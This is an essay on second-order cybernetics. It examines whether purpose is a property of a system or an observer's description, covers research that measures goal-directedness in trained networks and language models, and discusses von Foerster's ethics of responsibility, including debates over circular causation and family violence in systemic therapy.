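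The philosopher Peter Slezak would probably not be impressed. *Radical Constructivism* (2010), his contribution to the special issue, argues that unnecessary jargon hides claims that are either implausible or banal. This division is roughly right, and the strong denial is among the implausible claims. But people can still neglect a banal claim in practice, as when an engineer forgets that somebody chose temperature as the variable to control.

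Second-order cybernetics needs only the modest version. Glanville set out to show how the core ideas von Glasersfeld listed exist in second-order cybernetics, but this overlap does not make one theory depend on the other. An observer can select variables and see from a limited perspective whether or not the world is knowable apart from her. A theory of observers can apply to its own author without implying that it is untrue. Disturbance and participation are hard to reconcile with the strong denial, because they require something for the observer to disturb or take part in. An anthropologist who wonders whether her presence has reduced the quarrels in a village may find it convenient to believe that it has not, but her question makes sense only if that belief could be wrong.

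## Is a system's purpose a property of it or a description of it?

People attribute purposes to torpedoes, frogs and hospitals as well as to one another. Such a claim might report a property of the system, in which case the speaker can be wrong, or it might express what the speaker finds interesting or useful about the system. The founding paper of cybernetics contains both views.

The paper grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

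In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study any object through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, and its wording seems to leave the interpreter to decide whether behaviour is purposeful.

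But they also called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". A man who lifts a glass of water to his mouth selects the purpose, and his muscles follow without separate commands. They added that some machines, such as a torpedo that seeks its target, are intrinsically purposeful. A clock is not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands do not move towards a final condition. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose.

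Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and this narrower idea led to a testable hypothesis. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, then correct too far the other way. If each correction is two and a half times the error, a miss of 4 degrees becomes a miss of 6 on the other side, then 9. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback. Physiologists could investigate that without settling what "may be interpreted" means.

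### A stopped clock and a missing pin

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the 1943 definition was too broad. It would count a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January as purposeful, because the clock has reached a final condition that correlates with another event. It would also count a roulette wheel with a hidden weight, because the wheel ends in a definite position.

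In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their earlier paper to which their critic did "not emphatically object". They accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful and put it with the compass needle in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour. They also insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

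Taylor's two examples respond differently to being disturbed. The weighted wheel settles near the same place when someone spins it again from a different position, but if someone pushes the hands of the stopped clock to three, they stay there. Only the wheel has a stable end state in Ashby's sense. Requiring such a state for purpose excludes the clock but not a marble in a bowl, which few people would say is trying to reach the bottom.

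The test can also distinguish goals that look identical. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a question from the 1950 reply about a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a human being, were guiding the car. On an open road there may be none. But if the man hangs his red coat on a fence and runs on, a machine that steers towards red will hit the fence, while a driver who wants to run him down will keep following him. An observer can see this difference without opening the car, which supports their view that behaviour can be enough to identify a purpose. However, the observer has to think of a disturbance that makes the two goals produce different behaviour.

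People also pursue things that do not exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry pointed out in 1918 that someone can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find, and Taylor later raised the same difficulty against the cyberneticians. The 1943 paper required "signals from the goal", but a nonexistent pin cannot send signals. The obvious fix is to place the goal inside the seeker, as a thermostat can be set to a temperature the room has not yet reached, but this depends on internal structure, which the definition was supposed to ignore.

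In his rejoinder, printed in the same issue of the journal, Taylor located the goal in the seeker's mind. He proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Either the desire or the belief can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor meant this account to exclude the torpedo. But if beliefs can be tacit, someone who considers the torpedo purposeful can ask why its settings do not count as beliefs, and Taylor needs a further reason to exclude them.

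### The line in the cistern

A toilet cistern, the main example in *The Engineering of Purpose*, helps to separate two meanings of "purpose". Most cisterns have a line inside that marks the best water level for a flush. A float opens the inlet valve as the water falls and closes it as the water rises. Moving the float along its link changes the level at which the valve closes.

Suppose a plumber paints a new line three centimetres below the old one. The cistern still fills to the old level. If she moves the float instead, the level changes, so the float's position determines the level, not the line. The original line marks the level the manufacturer thought would give a good flush without wasting water. An experimenter who had only the tank and the valve could discover the level but might never guess that people wanted the water for flushing.

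In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher of biology Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A cistern serves the household's purpose but, on his view, has none itself, because a thing must have something at stake to have a purpose. An organism has needs because it must keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine exists even when switched off.

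Jonas identified a difference that does not depend on who is looking. A robot vacuum cleaner with a flat battery can be recharged after a year in a cupboard, but a mouse that has starved to death cannot be revived. He still needs to show that this difference makes a goal the organism's own. A candle flame also exists only while it keeps going, and it sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but it has no purposes. Something besides precariousness must therefore separate the mouse from the flame. The mouse can search for food by a new route when someone blocks the old one, which is the kind of behaviour that Rosenblueth and Wiener were trying to define.

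### Pask on systems that can answer

Gordon Pask looked instead at how an observer comes to know a system's goal. In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), he held that the observer invents the "purpose for" or "purpose of" a system. One of his examples was the frog's visual system.

Ten years earlier, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Walter Pitts had reported recording signals from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. One kind of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its field, stopped and then moved about. It did not respond when they moved only the background, a picture of grass and flowers. They asked whether there could be a better description of a system for detecting an accessible bug.

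The word "bug" goes beyond what the recordings show. The same researchers reported that a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, including a dangled bit of meat, and will starve among food that keeps still. Movement and size therefore control the leap, whether or not the object is an insect. Saying that the fibres are *for* catching insects answers a different question, about what they contribute to the frog's life. The observer chooses to ask that question, and to that extent Pask was right. But "invents" is too strong a word for the answer, because a biologist who said that the fibres were for finding mates could be wrong. If frogs inherited these fibres because the fibres helped their ancestors eat more, that is a fact about the history of frogs.

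Pask called systems like the frog "taciturn", meaning that an observer has to assert their goals or discover them from outside. "Language oriented" systems can state their goals, and anyone who knows their language can ask them to adopt new ones. A psychologist may spend weeks training a rat to press a lever, but she can ask a student to press it, and he can agree, refuse or ask why.

The distinction matters for experiments on people. Suppose a psychologist tells a volunteer to press a button as soon as a light comes on, and his responses are fast but full of errors. She may think she is measuring his nervous system, when in fact he has decided to finish early to catch a bus. If she treats him as taciturn, observing him without asking about his goals, she gets a curve of speeds and errors. By asking him, she may learn that he was never pursuing the goal she gave him.

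People's reports about themselves are also fallible. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The rightmost pair was chosen by 40 per cent of the shoppers and the leftmost by 12 per cent. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. A language-oriented system's reports give the observer extra evidence about its purpose, which she can check by changing the system's conditions and watching what it does.

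Von Foerster took up Pask's ideas in his 1979 address. An observer entering a system makes a first-order stipulation if he stipulates the system's purpose, and a second-order one if he stipulates his own. A consultant in a school might make the first kind by saying "this school exists to raise exam results" and the second by saying "I want to know why pupils leave at sixteen".

The word "stipulate" suits the consultant's own aim better than the school's. If he decides to find out why pupils leave, that largely makes it his aim, although, as with the stockings, he may be wrong about what drives him. He cannot make the school pursue exam results by announcing that it does. If the head teacher keeps putting money into the orchestra as results fall, his first-order stipulation describes the school poorly. His second-order stipulation, of his own aim, is still useful because it explains why he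 looked at leavers rather than the orchestra, but it cannot replace a description of how the school behaves.

### What a system does

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, used the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" to caution observers against taking official purposes at face value. He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose was to do what it constantly failed to do. He thought the maxim was a better starting point for inquiry than crediting people with good intentions.

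In *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2025) objected that, taken literally, the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does would mean that a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. A bus company does indefinitely many things, just as Ashby's pendulum has indefinitely many variables. Somebody has to pick which of the company's activities is its purpose, and the maxim gives no rule for picking.

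Disturbing the system and seeing what it restores supplies part of the missing rule. If the city buys electric buses, nobody works to restore the fumes, but if a road closes, the dispatchers reroute the buses to keep the service running. A complaints office might answer every letter after nine months. If a new manager halves the paperwork and within a year the staff have added forms until the delay is back at nine months, something in the office is maintaining the delay, whatever the office's stated purpose. Beer's maxim is much more useful when "does" means "goes on doing when somebody interferes". Even then, the delay might come from a budget that pays for only so many replies a month, though nobody in the office wants letters to wait.

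Daniel Dennett took a position between property and description. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later work, he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume the system will work as designed, as when someone sets an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

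In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict everything on Earth from physics. A woman answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation makes clear that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour and will pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle inside. The Martian can make the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and if he does not know about the intentional stance, the human's success will look miraculous to him. Dennett argues that such a Martian has missed a pattern that is really there.

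Dennett also saw that anybody can take this stance towards anything. One could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this only predicts that the lectern will not move, which we already knew. The describer is therefore free to adopt the stance but has no control over whether it improves predictions.

### Perfect maximisers and perfect minimisers

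Prediction also has a limit. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They split an agent into a reward R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The agent's policy, π, is its behaviour in every possible situation. A planner and a reward fit that policy if p(R) = π.

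Many explanations always fit. Take a woman who, whenever she has the choice, drinks tea rather than coffee.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea regardless | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A perfect maximiser of R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. Offering the woman cocoa or raising the price of tea shows the observer more of her policy, but all three kinds of explanation can also cover the new choices. A friend making her a drink needs to know which explanation is right. If the first row is right, the friend should make tea. In the second row she prefers coffee but has failed to get it every time, and in the third she doesn't care which she drinks.

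Armstrong and Mindermann proved that favouring simplicity does not rule out the silly explanations. These are about as simple as any that fit, because each needs little more than a statement of the policy itself. The account most of us would give of a real person, with stable preferences and characteristic mistakes, is probably more complicated. To prefer it, an observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that the observer cannot get from their behaviour.

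Beer's maxim is one such assumption. If a system never has the purpose of doing what it constantly fails to do, the second row is ruled out. The maxim is sensible for a complaints office but works badly for a man who has tried to give up smoking every January for twenty years, since it implies that he never wanted to stop.

The theorem concerns only behaviour. A physiologist who found that coffee made the woman feel sick would have another kind of evidence, but would be assuming that nausea counts against an outcome. The theorem shows only that somebody has to make this assumption, which nearly everyone would accept.

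### Formal tests for agents and beliefs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, a definition that suits experiments better. If an experimenter moves the cheese that a rat has learned to reach by turning left, the rat will turn right after some fruitless trips, because it had been turning left to get the cheese.

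The cistern fails this test. If a plumber connects the valve so that a rising float opens it, water runs into the overflow until someone intervenes, because the mechanism does not adapt. But a manufacturer who had known about the reversed valve would have built a different linkage, so the cistern and its manufacturer *together* do adapt. Whether there is an agent therefore depends on whether the system's boundary includes its designers. The same question arises for a neural network that has stopped learning but would have learned something else if its training had gone differently. The observer can answer it by experiment after drawing the boundary.

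*Formalising the Intentional Stance*, by Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and a co-author, turns Dennett's idea into mathematics. The framework covers any system that takes inputs and gives outputs, perhaps with some randomness. An interpretation assigns the system a state that combines something like belief with something like desire, and the system must act optimally given that state. The paper proves that every such system has an interpretation, although it may be trivial. A stone, for example, can be interpreted as having the goal of doing whatever it does. This proves the point of Dennett's lectern example, and it means that being able to describe a system as having goals is no evidence about the system.

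Another result is that only deterministic systems can have a description of this kind that fits them and nothing else. Suppose a machine chooses heads or tails at random. For both choices to be optimal, they must serve its goal equally well. A machine that always chose heads would then also be optimal, so the description would fit both machines.

Virgo and others (2025) applied similar reasoning in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* to Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Artificial life researchers had repeatedly built simple devices that regulated well but seemed to contain no model. Virgo and colleagues proved that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensory input.

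Roughly, for each internal state of the regulator, the observer collects the conditions of the world from which the regulator would go on succeeding, and calls this collection the regulator's belief. A lamp that is always on keeps a corridor lit at any hour, so its "belief" is that it could be any time. This model is trivial, and the theorem accommodates the apparent counterexamples by allowing such models. The theorem explicitly requires the observer, who imposes the model on the regulator from outside. However, she could not impose a model under which the regulator succeeds if it did not succeed.

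### Measuring goals in trained networks

Recent work on machine learning tries to measure how much a goal explains a system's behaviour instead of deciding whether the system has one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions that assume a system is pursuing a given goal with predictions that treat its choices as random. For a choice between two options, random guessing gives each a probability of ½. If the system takes the option that serves the goal 90 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction improves on guessing by 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of one. A system that takes it half the time scores 0. The score depends both on the system's behaviour and on the goal, or range of goals, that the researcher proposes.

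Language models are unusual subjects because they are language oriented in Pask's sense. A user can give one a goal in a sentence and ask it later what it is trying to do. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal they have been given. They set tasks in a simulated world of blocks that called for gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and used separate subtasks to estimate what each model was able to do. Suppose random play would earn 40 points on a task, a model's abilities should earn it 100, and it actually earns 85. Its score is

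(85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75.

Most of the models scored below the maximum, and prompts urging them to try harder had only a moderate effect. A low score is ambiguous, because a model that does well on each subtask may still have trouble combining them. The score also measures performance on the researchers' goal, so a model pursuing some other goal very effectively could score close to zero.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal, then put them in situations that pushed them towards competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but all the models drifted to some extent. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The second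 study's design is still good because it tests whether the goal survives a disturbance, much as the plumber did with the cistern.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) looked for something like the float, which neither of the other studies did. Their network steered a simulated mouse through a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They then found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. By altering the activity in those channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to a place where there was no cheese. The claim that the mouse was heading for the cheese was therefore partly a claim about those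 channels, and the researchers could have found it to be false.

### Taking a purpose claim apart

The claim that a robot vacuum cleaner's purpose is to clean the flat is partly about what the machine regulates. Suppose it leaves a room when its sensor has counted few dust particles for a minute. If its owner tapes over the sensor, it leaves after a minute with most of the dirt still on the floor. The machine was controlling the count, which usually went down with the dirt. She can also test whether it finds a new route around a chair or learns to avoid a rug that keeps jamming its brush. In each case she changes something and sees what the machine preserves, and her expectations can turn out wrong.

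The manufacturer's intention is also a fact, but tape will not reveal it. The evidence for it is historical and consists of design documents and the engineers' memories. The manufacturer may have meant the machine to clean floors, or to map people's flats for advertisers while cleaning just well enough to sell. Establishing a purpose that comes from natural selection, like that of the frog's fibres, also requires historical evidence.

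Other parts depend on the person making the claim. She decides whether "the machine" includes the company that sends it new software every month. If it does, a system that never learned anything by itself may count as adaptive. She also decides which of its many effects to ask about. If it misses the same corner every day, she can say that it is trying to clean the whole flat and failing, or that it is trying to leave the flat slightly dirty and succeeding. Its behaviour alone can't settle which description is right. Her own purpose for it may also be something other than cleaning. If she bought it to amuse the cat, the tape has made it useless to her, because it now leaves the room before the cat notices it.

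## Undecidable questions and the observer's responsibility

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner cannot learn from its behaviour alone what purpose she should want it to serve, so she has to decide. Von Foerster's *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991) bases an account of responsibility on decisions of this kind. He gave it as the opening address of a Paris congress on ethics and family therapy, where many of his listeners had already adopted the idea that causality in families is circular.

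### From even numbers to free choices

Von Foerster's argument starts with arithmetic. The number 3,396,714 ends in an even digit, so it is divisible by two, and checking this would be just as quick if the number had seven million digits. Checking divisibility by three takes a little longer, but the digits add up to 33, so the number is divisible by three as well. Von Foerster called such questions decidable, because anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has already accepted the answer, even if nobody has worked it out yet. Working it out can take centuries. Fermat's last theorem, one of his examples, was still unproved in 1991, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

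Other questions are undecidable in principle, which for von Foerster meant that no agreed framework of rules settles them. He concluded, "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." This sounds contradictory because it uses "decide" in two senses. A question is undecidable when rules don't determine its answer, and a person decides it by choosing one. If rules determined the answer, there would be nothing left to choose. Since neither logic nor any other necessity forces a particular answer to an undecidable question, the person answering it is free to choose and responsible for the choice.

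People are also responsible for their answers to decidable questions. If a drug's dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a child who weighs 12 kilograms needs 60 milligrams. A nurse who gives 600 milligrams is responsible for the mistake, even though she was not free to choose what the correct dose was.

The argument is stronger when applied to whoever chose the rules. Suppose a housing office gives a flat to any family with at least 60 points, and a family living in a damp basement has 58. The clerk can work out that the family doesn't qualify, but somebody chose the threshold and decided how many points damp was worth. So the answer to a decidable question can depend on a choice someone made freely. The clerk has a choice too, because the rule doesn't settle whether he sends the family away or asks his manager for an exception.

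### Gödel, Goldbach and the navigator

Von Foerster cited Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem to show that undecidable questions turn up even in mathematics. The modern form of the theorem is that any consistent system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic contains statements that the rules can neither prove nor refute. Von Foerster reported this result fairly, but it does not provide the freedom he was looking for.

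Another of his examples, Goldbach's conjecture, shows why. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 12 is the sum of 5 and 7. Von Foerster thought mathematicians were right to keep looking for a proof because he believed their framework guaranteed a route from any point in it to any other, but Gödel's theorem rules out that guarantee. Suppose someone showed that the ordinary rules of arithmetic could neither prove nor refute the conjecture. If it were false, some even number above 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and anyone could refute the conjecture by checking a finite list of pairs for that number. Since no refutation is possible, there is no such number, so the conjecture would be true and nobody would be free to decide otherwise.

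Euclid's parallel axiom would have been a better example of an undecidable question for von Foerster. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the other axioms, and they can replace it and study a different geometry. A navigator has less freedom, because her preference for one geometry doesn't change the angles of a triangle on the globe. A triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees rather than Euclid's 180.

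None of this sinks the argument, since von Foerster himself said that nobody needs Gödel to find undecidable questions.

### Nobody was there to watch

Von Foerster's everyday example was the origin of the universe. He called the question undecidable because nobody was there to watch and because people give so many different answers, including a creation 4,000 or 5,000 years ago, a universe with no beginning or end, and the Big Bang. He claimed to trust the Taoist sage Chuang Tse most, because Chuang Tse was the oldest source and therefore closest to the event.

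Neither reason is good enough. Investigators can often work out where a fire began although nobody saw it start, and people may disagree about the cause even when the evidence supports one answer. Von Foerster mentioned some of the evidence for the Big Bang, the remnants that radio antennas pick up. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported this faint radiation in 1965. The Big Bang theory had predicted it, while the theory of an unchanging universe had trouble explaining it. In 1990, the year before the Paris address, the COBE satellite found that its spectrum matched the prediction almost exactly. We can therefore use evidence to decide how long ago the universe was hot and dense, though why there is a universe at all may well be undecidable in his sense.

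A defender could reply that relying on evidence is itself a choice of framework. Someone who believes that God made the universe 5,000 years ago, with light from distant galaxies already on its way, can reconcile any observation with that belief. Nobody can prove that he should reason differently without assuming some standard of reasoning. But he probably applies ordinary standards when he smells gas or buys a used car, so we can at least ask him why he doesn't apply them here.

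### Choosing without proof

Von Foerster held that a choice is not arbitrary just because no proof settles it, saying that the complement of necessity is choice rather than chance. Reasons can rule out some choices and leave several others open. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last intensive-care bed. No theorem settles who should have it, but if the bed would probably save one of them and make little difference to the other, the doctor has a strong reason to choose the first, and tossing a coin would be hard to justify. If their prospects were equal, a coin might be the fairest method.

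Von Foerster left little room for such reasons. He told the congress that when he asked people to justify their view on whether they discover or invent the world, they built a framework that rested on another undecidable question. If every reason rests on an undecidable question, no reason can count against a choice, and calling a person responsible for a choice means only that she made it.

His example of a murderer has the same problem. He said that nobody can know whether the man is or was insane, and that experts are responsible for whatever they say about it. But we hold experts responsible because they can do the job badly. One might never interview the man, or might ignore the fact that he hid the knife and washed his clothes, which suggests he knew he had done something wrong. An expert can be careless in these ways only if something could count as evidence of the man's sanity, so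 being responsible for an answer requires some answers to be better than others, even if none can be proved.

### "Thou shalt" and "I shall"

Von Foerster distinguished morals from ethics by how people see their relation to the world. People who see themselves as independent observers, watching the world go by, can tell others "Thou shalt", which is the origin of moral codes. Ethics originates in the "I shall" of people who see themselves as participants, dependent on one another, and who can tell only themselves what to do.

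Von Foerster found support in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which holds that ethics cannot be put into words. Wittgenstein observed that the first thought on hearing a law of the form "Thou shalt" is "And what if I do not do it?" He thought that ethics has nothing to do with reward and punishment in the usual sense, and that any ethical reward must lie in the action itself. Von Foerster therefore made it a rule to keep ethics implicit in whatever he said and to avoid moralising. A hospital manager could follow this rule by writing "I decided to close the ward" instead of "the ward had to close".

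The rule is good, but the *Tractatus* gives no reason to prefer the first person. In that book, meaningful sentences picture possible facts, and values are not facts, so "I ought to keep my promise" is no more meaningful than "You ought to keep yours".

It is also doubtful that interdependence requires silence about other people's conduct. If a man's bath overflows through the ceiling of the flat below, the woman living there can tell him to turn off the tap because his conduct affects her. An independent observer across town has less standing to do so. Von Foerster described the participants' world as one whose rules "we are now inventing", and people who make rules together can say "we shall" and remind each other of what they agreed. He himself went beyond "I shall" when he accused others of avoiding responsibility and urged them always to increase the number of choices.

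Someone who says only "I shall" can still criticize. "I shall not sign this report" or "I shall call the police" may work very well, especially if the other person needs the speaker's cooperation. But "I shall not hit anyone" does not help a woman whose husband is hitting her, because he is the one who has to stop and somebody has to be able to tell him so.

Von Foerster hoped that ethics would show itself in dialogue instead. He recalled that Mead used to learn languages by pointing at things and noting what people said. In one place she heard "chumulu" every time, and later learned that it meant "pointing with finger". He thought language does more than point, because it invites another person to respond, and he saw this reaching out as the root of conscience. But reaching out may not be enough for conscience, since a swindler also pays close attention to how his listener responds.

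### Copying machines, chains of command and clean hands

This freedom can be a burden, and von Foerster listed devices for passing it on. In a hierarchy, everyone can say "I was told to do X". Politicians say they have "no choice but X", when they should say they had many choices and decided on X. Objectivity, which he had already rejected as a theory of knowledge, was another device because it reduces the observer to "a copying machine".

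A claim to have no choice is easy to examine by asking what else the person could have done and what the consequences would have been. A minister who has "no choice" but to close a hospital could perhaps raise a tax or close a different one. She means that she thinks these options are worse, and if she said so, people could argue with her. A bank clerk with a gun to his head could also refuse, strictly speaking, but few people would blame him for handing over the money. Von Foerster's rewording implies that both have a choice but doesn't help us judge how much blame either deserves.

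Hierarchies can obscure who is responsible, as when six officials approve a plan because each assumes another has read it. They can also make it clear, since a pharmacist with a question about a dose knows to ask the doctor who signed the prescription.

Objectivity can likewise weaken or strengthen responsibility. A lender can blame a credit score for a decision, but in 1847 counting deaths helped to show doctors at the Vienna General Hospital that they were harming their patients. Ignaz Semmelweis compared two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives, and concluded that the doctors were carrying something deadly on their hands from the autopsy room. In April, 18.3 per cent of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died. He introduced handwashing with chlorinated lime in mid-May, and in June 2.2 per cent died. Responsibility became harder to avoid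 because anyone could count the deaths, whatever they thought of doctors.

Von Foerster derived all these devices from a choice between seeing ourselves as apart from the universe and seeing ourselves as part of it, a question he called undecidable. He thought that people who see themselves as apart from the universe discover its rules, while those who see themselves as part of it invent them. The Semmelweis case also counts against this choice, because Semmelweis was part of what he studied, since he did autopsies too, yet he discovered how the disease spread rather than inventing it.

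### Who is responsible for a blow?

Family therapists had a practical reason to think of causes as circular. Ray and Simms describe in *Embracing Cybernetics* how Bateson's research team shifted attention from causes inside individuals to the relationships between them. If a father nags his son for staying out late, and the son stays out to avoid the nagging, asking who started it rarely helps, but either of them can break the loop.

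Violence is a much harder case, and a common one. McConaghy and Cottone, in *The Systemic View of Violence* (1998), cite an estimate that 18 to 36 per cent of women experience physical abuse by a male partner at some time in their lives. They list assumptions that the therapist Michele Bograd found in the traditional systemic approach, including that abuse helps to maintain the family system and that every member takes an equal part in perpetuating it. The crudest version, which they quote from a 1988 textbook, is that a sadist and a masochist require each other equally.

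Bograd replied in 1984 that there was little logical or empirical support for the idea that women provoke men into abusing them. She insisted that expressing anger in words is different from retaliating physically, and that everyone can control what they do. Virginia Goldner argued in 1985 that family therapists had neglected gender and the inequalities that come with it. In 1987, Laurie MacKinnon and Dusty Miller extended the criticism to the "new epistemology", the family therapists' name for ideas drawn from Bateson, Maturana and von Foerster.

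Bateson had made the problem worse by calling power a myth. He reasoned that even a powerful man depends on information from other people and responds to it, so nobody controls a system from one side. *Theorizing about power* describes early systemic therapy as having censored the concept under his influence. In 1989 the therapist Paul Dell admitted that the systemic view gave therapists no way to distinguish abusers from victims, or even to talk about violence, but he did not give it up. Palmer (2024) explains in *Gregory Bateson, Fourfold Vision and the Myth of Power* that Dell assigned circular causes to the domain of scientific explanation and power to the domain of experience and description.

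Dell conceded too much, because violence belongs to scientific explanation as well as to experience. A broken wrist, for example, shows up on an X-ray. Circular descriptions can also represent unequal influence. Suppose each extra point of a husband's anger raises his wife's fear by 0.8 of a point the next day, while each extra point of her fear changes his anger by 0.1. The causation is circular, but his effect on her is eight times as large as hers on him. Phillip Guddemi, whose work Palmer discusses, accordingly proposed treating power as "relational asymmetry".

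Even an accurate measure of influence would not settle who is responsible. Suppose a baby cries until its father shouts, the shouting makes it cry harder, and he shakes it. The crying is part of the loop and a cause of the shaking, but the baby bears no responsibility. The father could have put it down and left the room. Circular causes therefore do not imply shared blame, and therapists who thought they did made a mistake that the circular view did not require.

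Cottone and Greenwell (1992), in *Beyond Linearity and Circularity*, help explain the mistake by distinguishing several meanings of "linear", including "in one direction" and "in chronological order". A blow goes from one person to another at a particular moment, even if the quarrels before and after it form a cycle.

Other therapists defended the wider view. *An Ecosystemic View of Family Violence* (1989) agrees that therapists must not blame the victim, but warns against simply blaming the "victimizer" too. It looks for solutions in the context that connects the two. Context matters if a woman stays because her husband controls the bank account and the tenancy. Palmer sees inequality within a couple as reflecting wider contexts like these, and Bograd also wanted therapists to look at the patriarchal setting of abuse. But a solution that connects the couple does not help a woman who needs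 to leave tonight. The relationship also explains very little if a man has hit three partners who treated him in quite different ways, and he is then the obvious place to look for the cause.

McConaghy and Cottone argued instead that nature is amoral, and that a leopard does no wrong by killing a gazelle. They held that violence is wrong only from a human point of view, so therapists should work from a moral or legal consensus against it and protect a person in danger even at the expense of the family system. Their practical advice is sound, but consensus is a poor basis for it. English law generally treated a husband as incapable of raping his wife until the House of Lords abolished the rule in October 1991. People who condemned such rapes before then were right, although the law did not support them.

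The Paris address gives therapists mixed guidance here. Von Foerster told the congress about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh, on the street between the Jewish and Arab quarters. Asked which side was right, the friend said that both were, and that the problem was trust, not truth. But if a woman says her husband broke her wrist and he says she fell, they cannot both be right, and she has little reason to trust a therapist who won't try to find out what happened. Feminist theorists of knowledge have handled this problem better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, they criticise flawed conceptions of objectivity while defending their own results as advances in knowledge.

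Von Foerster, however, agrees with the critics about excuses. A man who beats his wife and says "she made me do it" is claiming that he had no choice. A therapist who describes the violence as a pattern between the couple may give him that excuse and may persuade his wife that she is partly to blame. Second-order cybernetics treats the therapist as part of the system, which gives the therapist a reason to notice these effects and to stop assuming that neutrality is harmless.

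She can also combine therapy with taking a stand. *Where is the Child in Family Therapy Service After Family Violence* describes a Norwegian family service whose staff offer therapy but also name violence explicitly, arrange safety precautions, and work with the police and child protection services. The study concludes that the service should make more use of standard assessment tools. This is only one service, but it shows that therapists can think about relationships and still take sides.

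### Answerable to whom?

In his address, von Foerster holds people responsible for their choices but says little about whom they must answer to. Krippendorff asks cyberneticians to accept accountability to "those who may have to live in the realities" that their own way of talking supports or brings about. His model of conversation includes someone absent from von Foerster's "I shall", a person who can ask "Why did you do that to me?" and expect an answer.

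Suppose a therapist writes "mutual conflict" in her notes about a violent marriage, and a judge later reads them when deciding where the children will live. On von Foerster's account, she is responsible for her choice of words. On Krippendorff's, she also owes the mother an explanation, preferably while the notes can still be changed. An architect who designs a block of flats without a lift similarly owes an explanation to the tenant who cannot climb the stairs. The same duty applies when the question was decidable, so the nurse who got her sum wrong has to answer to the child's parents.

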